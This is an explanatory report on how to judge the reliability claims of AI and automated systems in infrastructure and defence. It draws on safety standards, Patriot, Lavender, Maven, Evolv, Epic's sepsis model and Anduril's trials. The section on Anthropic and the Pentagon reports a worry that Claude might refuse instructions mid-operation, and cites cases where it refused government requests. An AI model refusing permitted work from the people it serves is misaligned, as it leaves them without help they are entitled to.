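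The rule also treats errors one at a time. A systematic failure can produce a hundred wrong outputs in an hour, and these may do far more than a hundred times the damage of one. A grid can keep running after losing one generator, but perhaps not after losing ten at once. Where many errors could occur together, the owner should estimate the damage they would do together.

### Numerical targets in industry and aviation

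Engineers have long based limits on failure on the harm it would cause. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, expressed as a probability per demand for functions that are rarely needed and as a rate per hour for those in frequent or constant use.

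| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a boiler gets dangerously high once in five years, and the owner will tolerate a burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown device may then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which puts it at level 3.

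A vendor can't earn a level with a good test score alone. The figures in the table apply to random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which get stricter as the level rises. Those methods depend on a detailed specification that engineers can trace the code back to, and a learned model usually lacks one. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary office computing.

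An owner can often lower the required p by reducing C. If a conventional shutdown device protects the boiler, and the AI system that suggests its settings cannot override the device, a bad suggestion may lead to an hour's lost output instead of an explosion. In the threshold rule, cutting C from 1,000 to 10 lowers the required p from 99.875% to 87.5%. Raising a model's p from 87.5% to 99.875% could take years, if it is possible at all.

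Aviation has a stricter target. American and European regulators want each failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this on the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them, which gives one in a billion for each condition.

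Nobody flies a billion hours to demonstrate this. For software, regulators set how rigorously a company must develop and verify each program according to the harm its failure could cause, rather than asking for a failure probability. Typical AI performance falls far short of the billion-hour target. An image detector that made one decision a minute and was right 99.875% of the time would make an error about every 13 hours.

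### What the December 2025 guidance asks of owners

The guidance from CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. The agencies ask owners to first determine whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is the best option, owners should set performance thresholds and safety requirements before adopting it.

In the fictional generator case, the company wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and it requires false alarms to be rare. The case is a useful model, but the only risk it lists is premature replacement of equipment, and none of its targets limits the share of failures that the system may miss. A real owner should add such a limit, since a hospital generator that stops without warning could do much more harm than a part replaced too early.

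The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, partly because the models may hallucinate and partly because the agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself. They expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while predictive models run closer to the machinery.

Under this advice, a language model can clearly draft next month's maintenance plan but not decide whether a boiler keeps running. A harder case is a model that summarises alarms for an operator, who then makes the decision. If the operator has no time to read the alarms, an invented detail in the summary could determine the outcome. An owner would be wise to treat that summary as part of a safety decision.

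The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control settings, they suggest safety limits and independent sensor readings that prompt a person to step in. Owners should know how a system's false alarms compare with the base rate of real events, and set thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. They should also negotiate contracts that let operators switch AI features off and require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice.

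### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), contains no error rate either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and rigorous verification and realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official 2018 paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to small drones, but it leaves each programme to decide how much error is too much.

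The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, though many people believe it bans fully autonomous ones. The article in War on the Rocks points this out, and argues that the human judgment that matters is the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so it probably falls outside the directive, even though its errors, like a weapon's, can kill people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

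The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by late November, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Gallego worried that such a quick rewrite would weaken testing and commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would write the standard of human judgment into law, so a defence secretary could not change it by issuing a new directive.

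KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a programme should state in its requirements how much error it can bear, and requirements are hard to change once a contractor has built the system.

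### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and its customer, the Pentagon, disagreed publicly about whether AI was reliable enough for a particular use. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

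Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. It called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But it said that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets with no person involved, and that using them would endanger soldiers and civilians. It says the Pentagon did not accept its offer to work together on improving reliability. Because the objection is to current systems, better ones could in principle overcome it. However, Anthropic did not specify what error rate would be low enough, so it is difficult to say when its objection would lapse.

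The Pentagon holds that the law sets the limits on military AI and that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use it within those limits. The White House memorandum made this general policy in June, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon also feared a practical consequence, that people could die if the model refused instructions during an operation.

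Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly worried about different failures. Anthropic worried that a model would pick the wrong target, while the Pentagon worried that it would stop helping. An operator notices a refusal immediately and can turn to another tool if one is ready, though in combat even a short delay may be deadly. The operator may not notice a wrong target, because it may look exactly like a right one. A buyer therefore needs one limit for wrong targets and another for refusals.

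A system may not be reliable enough for a use that is lawful, and the Pentagon's own directive requires testing to find out whether it is. The Pentagon knows the conditions of use and bears responsibility for the outcome, but the developer knows the model's weaknesses better than most customers do. A commander should therefore weigh the developer's warning as evidence, whoever has the final say.

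In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that on 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the law behind that designation doesn't require malicious intent, and it relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them. The legal question was whether the Pentagon could reasonably exclude the company, so the ruling didn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

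Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that they need not act until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

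## Reading a vendor's reliability claim

A vendor's brochure will usually include a percentage, but "95% accurate" seldom means that a particular output has a 95% chance of being right. The threshold rule uses that chance, so a buyer usually can't compare the brochure's figure directly with how often the system must be right.

Suppose the claim means that a detector finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are right. As in the earlier launcher example, most alarms are false because launchers are rare.

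If the vendor tested the same detector on equal numbers of launchers and trucks, 95% of its alarms would be right. The vendor could honestly report this figure even though five in six of the alarms the operator sees would be false.

A buyer can quickly convert one figure into the other using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. In the vendor's test, the odds rise from 1 to 1 before an alarm to 19 to 1 after it, a probability of 95%. In the field, they rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, or 16%. For 90% of the field alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 11 of the 9,900 other vehicles, or roughly 0.1% instead of 5%. A buyer should therefore get both rates from the vendor and combine them with his own estimate of the base rate.

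### Eight questions about a percentage

A single percentage can hide more than the base rate. Each row of this table gives two situations in which a vendor could truthfully advertise 95%.

| Question | One possible answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which metric? | Share of launchers found | Share of alarms that are right |
| Counted over what? | Every vehicle | Only the vehicles on which the software gave an answer |
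| On which data? | Images the vendor collected | Images from the buyer's own drones |
| In which conditions? | Clear daylight | Dust, dusk and camouflage nets |
| Tested by whom? | The vendor | A laboratory the buyer chose |
| Which version? | Last year's | The one on delivery |
| What margin of error? | 19 right out of 20 | 1,900 right out of 2,000 |
| Compared with which human baseline? | Analysts who score 98% | Analysts who score 80% |

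Asking the second question can reveal more than one misleading way of counting. If the software declines to label 200 of 1,000 images and labels 760 of the rest correctly, it is right on 95% of its answers but on only 76% of the images. In video, a detector tested on 20 vehicles, each shown in five frames, is right in 95 of 100 frames if it misses one vehicle entirely, and the vendor can call this 100 tests although it is much closer to 20.

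A test of only 20 images proves little. If the system gets 19 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, whereas 1,900 right out of 2,000 narrows the range to between 94% and 96%. These ranges account only for chance in which images were chosen. If the test images differ from those in the field, the estimate can be wrong, and a larger test with the same kind of images would make the buyer more confident in it.

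In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) sensibly told federal agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that is as similar as possible to the data in actual use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, illustrates why similarity matters. The disaster agency FEMA bought a model that assessed storm damage from aerial images. FEMA officials found that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions its training images didn't cover.

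A standard test cannot yet replace these questions. Officials at NIST, the US standards institute, told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet because AI services vary so much. Whoever runs a test therefore has to choose the cases and the scoring, which affect the result.

The human baseline should come from people who do the same task on the same images with the same time limit. Comparing the system with the buyer's existing software is also useful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. A good accuracy score alone could not have reversed that decision.

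### Patriot in the Gulf War

The best-documented dispute over a reliability claim concerns the Patriot missile (again, not an AI case). On 15 February 1991, President Bush told workers at the Raytheon plant that made it, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) recounts how the Army and Raytheon lowered their claims over the following 19 months. The claims fell partly because the evidence improved, and the figures also differed partly because they counted different things.

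| Source of the figure | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President Bush, February 1991 | Patriot "intercepted" the Scud | 41 of 42 |
| Army project manager, February 1992 | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from the defended area | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| Army, April 1992 | The same, after a reassessment | Over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel |
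| Army, 1992, warheads only | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead | 52% of engagements |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence that Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead | About 9% of engagements |

The project manager was assessing his own system, and his evidence was poor. Davis (1992) testified for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm* that one of his two main sources was a spreadsheet of telephone reports, in which operators sometimes claimed to have destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The spreadsheet's compiler said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance. The other source was a draft report on ground damage, which relied on one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He visited sites days or weeks after the attacks, when soldiers had often filled the craters, and covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. The report counted a warhead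 as destroyed unless someone found damage, although some units never looked for any.

That assumption was especially generous because many Scuds may have failed on their own. *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) mentions a Scud warhead that crashed into a building in Tel Aviv before Patriot was operational in Israel. Searchers recovered it intact. The paper also quotes the chairman of the House committee that investigated the claims, who said that the Army counted a dud as a kill if a Patriot had tried to intercept it.

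The Army's scoring also had no category for "unknown". Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress, argued that this forced a definite verdict on every engagement, and that the Army tended to count an engagement as a kill when the data were incomplete. Suppose that of ten engagements three are clear hits, two are clear misses and five are unclear. The reported success rate then depends mostly on a scoring rule that the audience never sees. It is 30% if the unclear engagements count as misses, 60% if they are left out and 80% if they count as hits.

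The Army's success rate also depended on its choice to count engagements rather than missiles. Crews typically fired two missiles at each target and fired some at false targets. The Los Angeles Times (1992) put the Army's claimed warhead kills at about two dozen. With 158 Patriots fired, that is one claimed kill for every six or seven missiles. An officer needs this figure to work out how long his stock will last. A rate per engagement also leaves out the Scud that hit Dhahran, because the clock fault kept the battery from engaging it.

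In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO reported strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in 9% of Patriot engagements, or about four of roughly 47. It found weaker evidence for another 16% and concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to tell how well Patriot did. The 9% is easy to misread as Patriot's true success rate, but the real number of kills could have been higher or, if some of the strong evidence was misleading, lower.

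The Army stood by its revised figures and said it had gone back to the raw data on every shot. Robert Stein, a senior manager at Raytheon, instead pointed out that the coalition held together, Israel stayed out of the war and there was no widespread loss of civilian life. Those results mattered, and belief in Patriot may have helped bring them about, but they don't show how many warheads it stopped. Lewis and Postol note that fewer than one Scud in four reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because Scuds were so inaccurate, so judging Patriot by low casualties requires estimating what the Scuds would have done unopposed. Peter Zimmerman, an analyst who had cooperated with Raytheon, thought such a comparison supported modest success in Israel, but that the survey in Saudi Arabia was too incomplete to attempt one there.

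The evidence from Patriot's critics also had problems. Postol and Lewis examined television footage of about half the engagements and found no convincing sign that Patriot had destroyed any warhead. Experts told GAO (1992) that such footage was not a reliable way to count hits and misses. In *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the video analysis. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) replied in the same journal, and eight years after the war the two sides still had not agreed on the number of hits. This disagreement was probably inevitable, because digital recorders were running in only three of the roughly 47 engagements.

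### What Lavender's 90% measured

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, which is run by Israelis and Palestinians, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, as reposted by iSideWith, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The magazine also reported that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

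In some respects this was a better test than Patriot's. The sample was random and came from the system's real output. Because the checkers looked only at people Lavender had marked, the 90% is a precision, the figure used in the threshold rule. If they checked 300 people, the margin of error was only about 3.5 percentage points either way.

The weakness was in what counted as a correct answer. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so someone could be affiliated with it without being a lawful target. Longreads (2024) quotes the magazine's report that Lavender was known to occasionally mark people with only a loose connection to militant groups. A check for affiliation could have counted some of these people as correct. Intelligence staff also judged which answers were correct, and they may have shared some of the mistaken assumptions built into the system. So precision could have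 been 90% for affiliation but noticeably lower for lawful targets, and the published accounts give no way to tell how much lower.

Even at face value, the 90% figure means that 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked were marked wrongly. The sources said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. That check catches a wrongly marked woman but almost no wrongly marked men, so the threshold rule's r (the share of errors that a check catches) would be close to zero.

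The army describes the human role differently, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to John's CNN report, *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, the army did not dispute that the tool existed but denied using AI to identify suspected militants. If its officers did review each case carefully, the error rate of the actual strikes would have been lower than Lavender's. But the army does not appear to have published an error rate for either, and the magazine's account rests on anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also found no indication that anyone corrected the model during operational use. Without such corrections, a sample from the war's second week would become less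 and less informative about later lists.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners that schools, hospitals and stadiums use to screen people for weapons. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceptive advertising. The FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, but that in schools they had missed weapons and flagged harmless items. In one case a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

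The main reason to distrust a pair of claims like Evolv's is that the detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the sensitivity setting. A higher setting catches more knives but also raises more false alarms on items like laptops. A vendor could quote the detection rate from a high setting and the false alarm rate from a low one, even though no single setting achieves both. Both figures should come from the setting the customer will use.

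The 50% figure presumably means that the scanner stopped about half the students who walked through without a weapon. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search around 500 of them every morning. If the figure meant that half of all alarms were false, the scanner would be superb, because so few students carry weapons that even a very good scanner would stop many innocent students for each weapon it found.

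Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can do, and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the FTC had objected to past marketing language and had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That is fair, because the case was about advertising, but it also means the settlement didn't establish how often the scanners miss a weapon.

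### Why claims run high without fraud

A vendor can overstate a system's reliability by reporting the best of many test results, even if it never lies or alters any data. Suppose ten vendors offer detectors that are all right 90% of the time, and a buyer tests each one on 200 images. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will be about 93% on average. The winning vendor will then advertise a score that it really achieved but is unlikely to repeat. Something similar happens inside a company when developers try dozens of versions on one test set and release the one with the top score.

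Demonstrations involve a cruder kind of selection, because a vendor naturally picks a task and a day that suit the product. According to Hildreth, the Army's engineering tests of the improved Patriot against missile targets were all successful before the war. But the engineers had designed Patriot for Soviet missiles that flew at up to 5,900 feet per second, while Iraq's modified Scuds reached 7,200 and broke up on the way down. The commander of the US Patriot forces in Israel later compared this to training for a fastball and facing a knuckleball. The good test record also influenced the wartime scores, because the Army's assessment assumed that Patriots could be expected to destroy Scuds.

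Test sets often resemble training data more than the vendor realises. A developer might collect 10,000 images from 50 drone flights, shuffle them and set a tenth aside for testing. No image appears in both sets, yet almost every test image shows a road and a season, and often a truck, that are also in the training images. Setting aside whole flights, or better still whole regions, makes the test harder and gives a more accurate measure of reliability.

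Buyers could correct for all this, but many also want the system to succeed. Patriot's reputation helped justify budget requests for improving it and for other missile defence programmes, so the Pentagon had little to gain from a lower score. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about other Gulf War weapons, including the F-117 aircraft and the Tomahawk missile, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or unverifiable. Even an honest programme manager who has spent years defending a purchase is badly placed to judge it, so someone whose career doesn't depend on the result should do the scoring.

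### What to secure by contract

Buyers have the most influence before they sign. Pentagon officials at first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because they wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They told GAO they then couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, but officials at all the agencies it spoke to described trouble with contract terms and testing.

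A buyer first needs access for testing, both before awarding the contract and for as long as the system is in use. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases, which is a cheap way to check vendors' claims. FEMA, by contrast, bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

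The contract should also entitle the buyer to the raw results, including the system's output, its confidence and the correct answer for every test case. Unlike a summary percentage, these let the buyer recalculate precision for their own base rate, count the cases the software declined and see whether errors cluster at dusk or in one district. The same clause should require the system to log its inputs and outputs in the field, and should give the buyer the rights to use that data. Officials running FEMA's damage model could not share its outputs with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract.

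A buyer also needs notice of updates, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, repeatedly runs the same tests on leading AI models, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. An operator of a power plant or a targeting system has a stronger reason to test each new version. The contract should let the operator keep the old version running until the new one passes the operator's tests, except when an update is an urgent security fix.

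Vendors will probably resist a right to publish faults more than any other contract term. GAO's review supports the case for such a right, although it covers only sharing between agencies. FEMA's staff never documented the weaknesses they had found in the damage model, and the agency kept the vendor for another year. Colleagues elsewhere could therefore have relied on the model, which FEMA has since retired, without knowing about its weaknesses. GAO recommended that the four agencies systematically collect and share such lessons, and all four agreed. Without a right to publish, outsiders may learn of faults only through the press, as they did with failures in trials of the defence company Anduril's systems.

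A military buyer can't publish everything, since an enemy could exploit a list of the images that fool a detector. The contract can still let the buyer warn allies and other cleared users at once and publish the overall error rates. A water company or a regional railway more often struggles with bargaining power, because a large vendor can refuse its terms. Several utilities that buy the same product could negotiate together and share one set of tests.

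## Why systems do worse in the field than in tests

A system may never match its test results in the field, even if the test was honest and used a large sample, because the weather, equipment, opponents and users differ from those in the test. The published evidence on this gap is uneven, and several well-known failures blamed on AI were failures of batteries, rotors or radio links.

### The Air Force's target detector

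In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right only about 25% of the time.

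The 90% figure often quoted as this program's success rate was actually the program's confidence in its own answers, including the many wrong ones. A maintenance model that was equally overconfident would appear to pass the 87.5% threshold for acting without a check, even though only one in four of its alerts was right.

Many models calculate confidence in a way that can keep it high on unfamiliar images. They score each label they were trained to use, such as "missile" or "truck", then scale the scores to add up to 100%. The resulting percentages show how each label scored relative to the others, but not whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

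Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the angle. Simpson also didn't say how many images the testers used.

### Where Maven's 60% comes from

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time.

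In March 2026 an Air Force Times article about the war in Iran repeated both figures in the present tense, adding that accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article credited the 2024 report, but a hurried reader could mistake the numbers for measurements from the war. They were at least two years old, and developers have retrained and replaced detectors since, so the figures don't show how often Maven was right in Iran.

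Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that detectors' accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military took them from the desert to the Philippines, and to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, also gives a success rate for Afghanistan and a count of false detections in Ukraine.

| Conditions | Reported result | Period |
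|---|---|---|
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | 60%, against 84% for analysts | 2024 or earlier |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | 2024 or earlier |
| Afghanistan | About 70% | 2021 or earlier |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Not stated |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | From 2022 |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | 10 false detections per square kilometre | Not stated |

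These numbers cover different algorithms, objects and places, and probably different metrics, so they don't form a trend. Manson also says Maven's developers struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because they had no human baseline. So the 84% is best read as the score of one group of analysts rather than a general standard for human performance.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer overall figure. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. Manson reports that a newer detector can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Someone deciding whether to rely on Maven needs test results for the current detector in the current theatre, and no public source provides them.

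### A hospital model with a measured gap

Hospitals count as critical infrastructure in the United States, and one of their AI systems allows an unusually clear comparison between the performance its seller claimed and its performance in use. Epic, which sells medical records software, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital.

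By Epic's figures, the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, Epic's figures depended on local work that a buyer could easily have overlooked.

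Comparisons this thorough seem to be rare for power grids and railways. A forecast from Texas shows how large an error extreme weather can cause, though it came from a planning study, not an AI system. In November 2020 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, estimated that demand in an extreme winter would peak at about 67,200 megawatts. It estimated that demand during the February 2021 storm would have reached about 76,800 megawatts, 14% higher, if it had not cut customers off.

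### Anduril's trials

Anduril is an American company that makes drones, uncrewed boats and Lattice, the software that controls them. On 27 November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* described a series of setbacks in Anduril's trials. A later Reuters report, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, found that some of the company's drones had performed worse in testing and combat than its claims of battlefield readiness suggested.

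In the most serious software incident, more than a dozen drone boats stopped during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

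| Event | Reported cause | Does it point to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boats stop off California, May 2025 | Boats didn't follow instructions | Perhaps to the control software, but not clearly to a learned model |
| Ghost X drone falls in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor malfunction | No |
| Fury jet damages its engine in a ground test, summer 2025 | Mechanical fault | No |
| Test of the Anvil counter-drone system starts a 22-acre fire, August 2025 | Not reported | Unknown |
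| Two Altius drones crash in Florida, November 2025 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Ghost drones struggle in Ukraine | Russian jamming of satellite navigation | No, though jamming also disrupts drones that use AI |
| Altius drones crash and miss targets in Ukraine | Not reported | Unknown |

None of these events is evidence that an AI model misread an image. A rotor failure is just as bad as a recognition failure for a commander who needs the drone, but the two call for different repairs and tests, so an investigator should distinguish between them before drawing any conclusion about AI.

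Anduril said the setbacks were typical of weapons development and didn't indicate underlying flaws in its technology. DroneXL (2025) reports that the company had corrected the rotor fault, though an Army officer thought the Ghost X still needed better power management in extreme cold. The published accounts don't include the number of successful trials. Two Altius crashes in five flights would be much more alarming than two in five hundred. A list of failures, like a vendor's list of successes, is a selective sample and can't by itself establish a failure rate.

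### Project Convergence in the Mojave

The US Army ran its largest Project Convergence experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops tested more than 90 technologies and concepts, including a new command network called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), against a unit that played the enemy. The temperature reached 50.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, and lithium-ion batteries performed poorly.

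DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated if it hovered for long while searching for targets. It also reports that high ridges interrupted radio links, so scouts had to move antennas uphill, which could have exposed their position. Jamming degraded the video until operators flew the drones higher. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was changing procedures, software and cooling.

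Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but one soldier had flown it less than half that far. Soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and chose shorter flights to fit in more of them, so the shorter distance doesn't show that the drone can't reach its advertised range. That range was still a poor guide for planning, because a unit that can use only half of it will need more launch sites to cover the same ground.

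The exercise revealed rather little about AI, because soldiers mostly identified targets by looking at the video themselves. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, an account of a Wall Street Journal report on the exercise, says they flew the drones for limited periods and did not make full use of the autonomous functions or AI tools. The problems were mostly with heat, power and communication, so it would be misleading to describe them as a failure of AI.

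Some equipment did well. A Shadow drone kept its link despite a jamming attempt, and scouts reported no crashes of one type of drone after they began using a separate antenna. Military officials said that better data sharing had cut the time to plan missions and brief troops by two thirds. Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* reports that Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called NGC2 functional but not yet optimised, and much improved since earlier tests.

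### Distribution shift

A detector learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects in its training images. In Afghanistan, people usually appeared against dusty yellow ground, so a model could partly rely on that contrast. In the Philippines, they appeared against thick green jungle, and that contrast was gone. In Ukraine, the objects changed as well as the background. Detectors couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with turrets blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had succeeded.

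A detector's overall accuracy can fall sharply in the field even if its accuracy in each kind of terrain stays the same, because the mix of terrain can change. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each terrain, weighted by the share of images from that terrain. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time in desert and 30% in jungle. Its overall accuracy would be 66% in a test with 90% desert images and 10% jungle images, but 38% in a campaign with 20% desert and 80% jungle. A buyer who knows the accuracy in each terrain and the expected mix can estimate this drop in advance, unless the mix includes terrain where nobody has tested the detector, such as snow.

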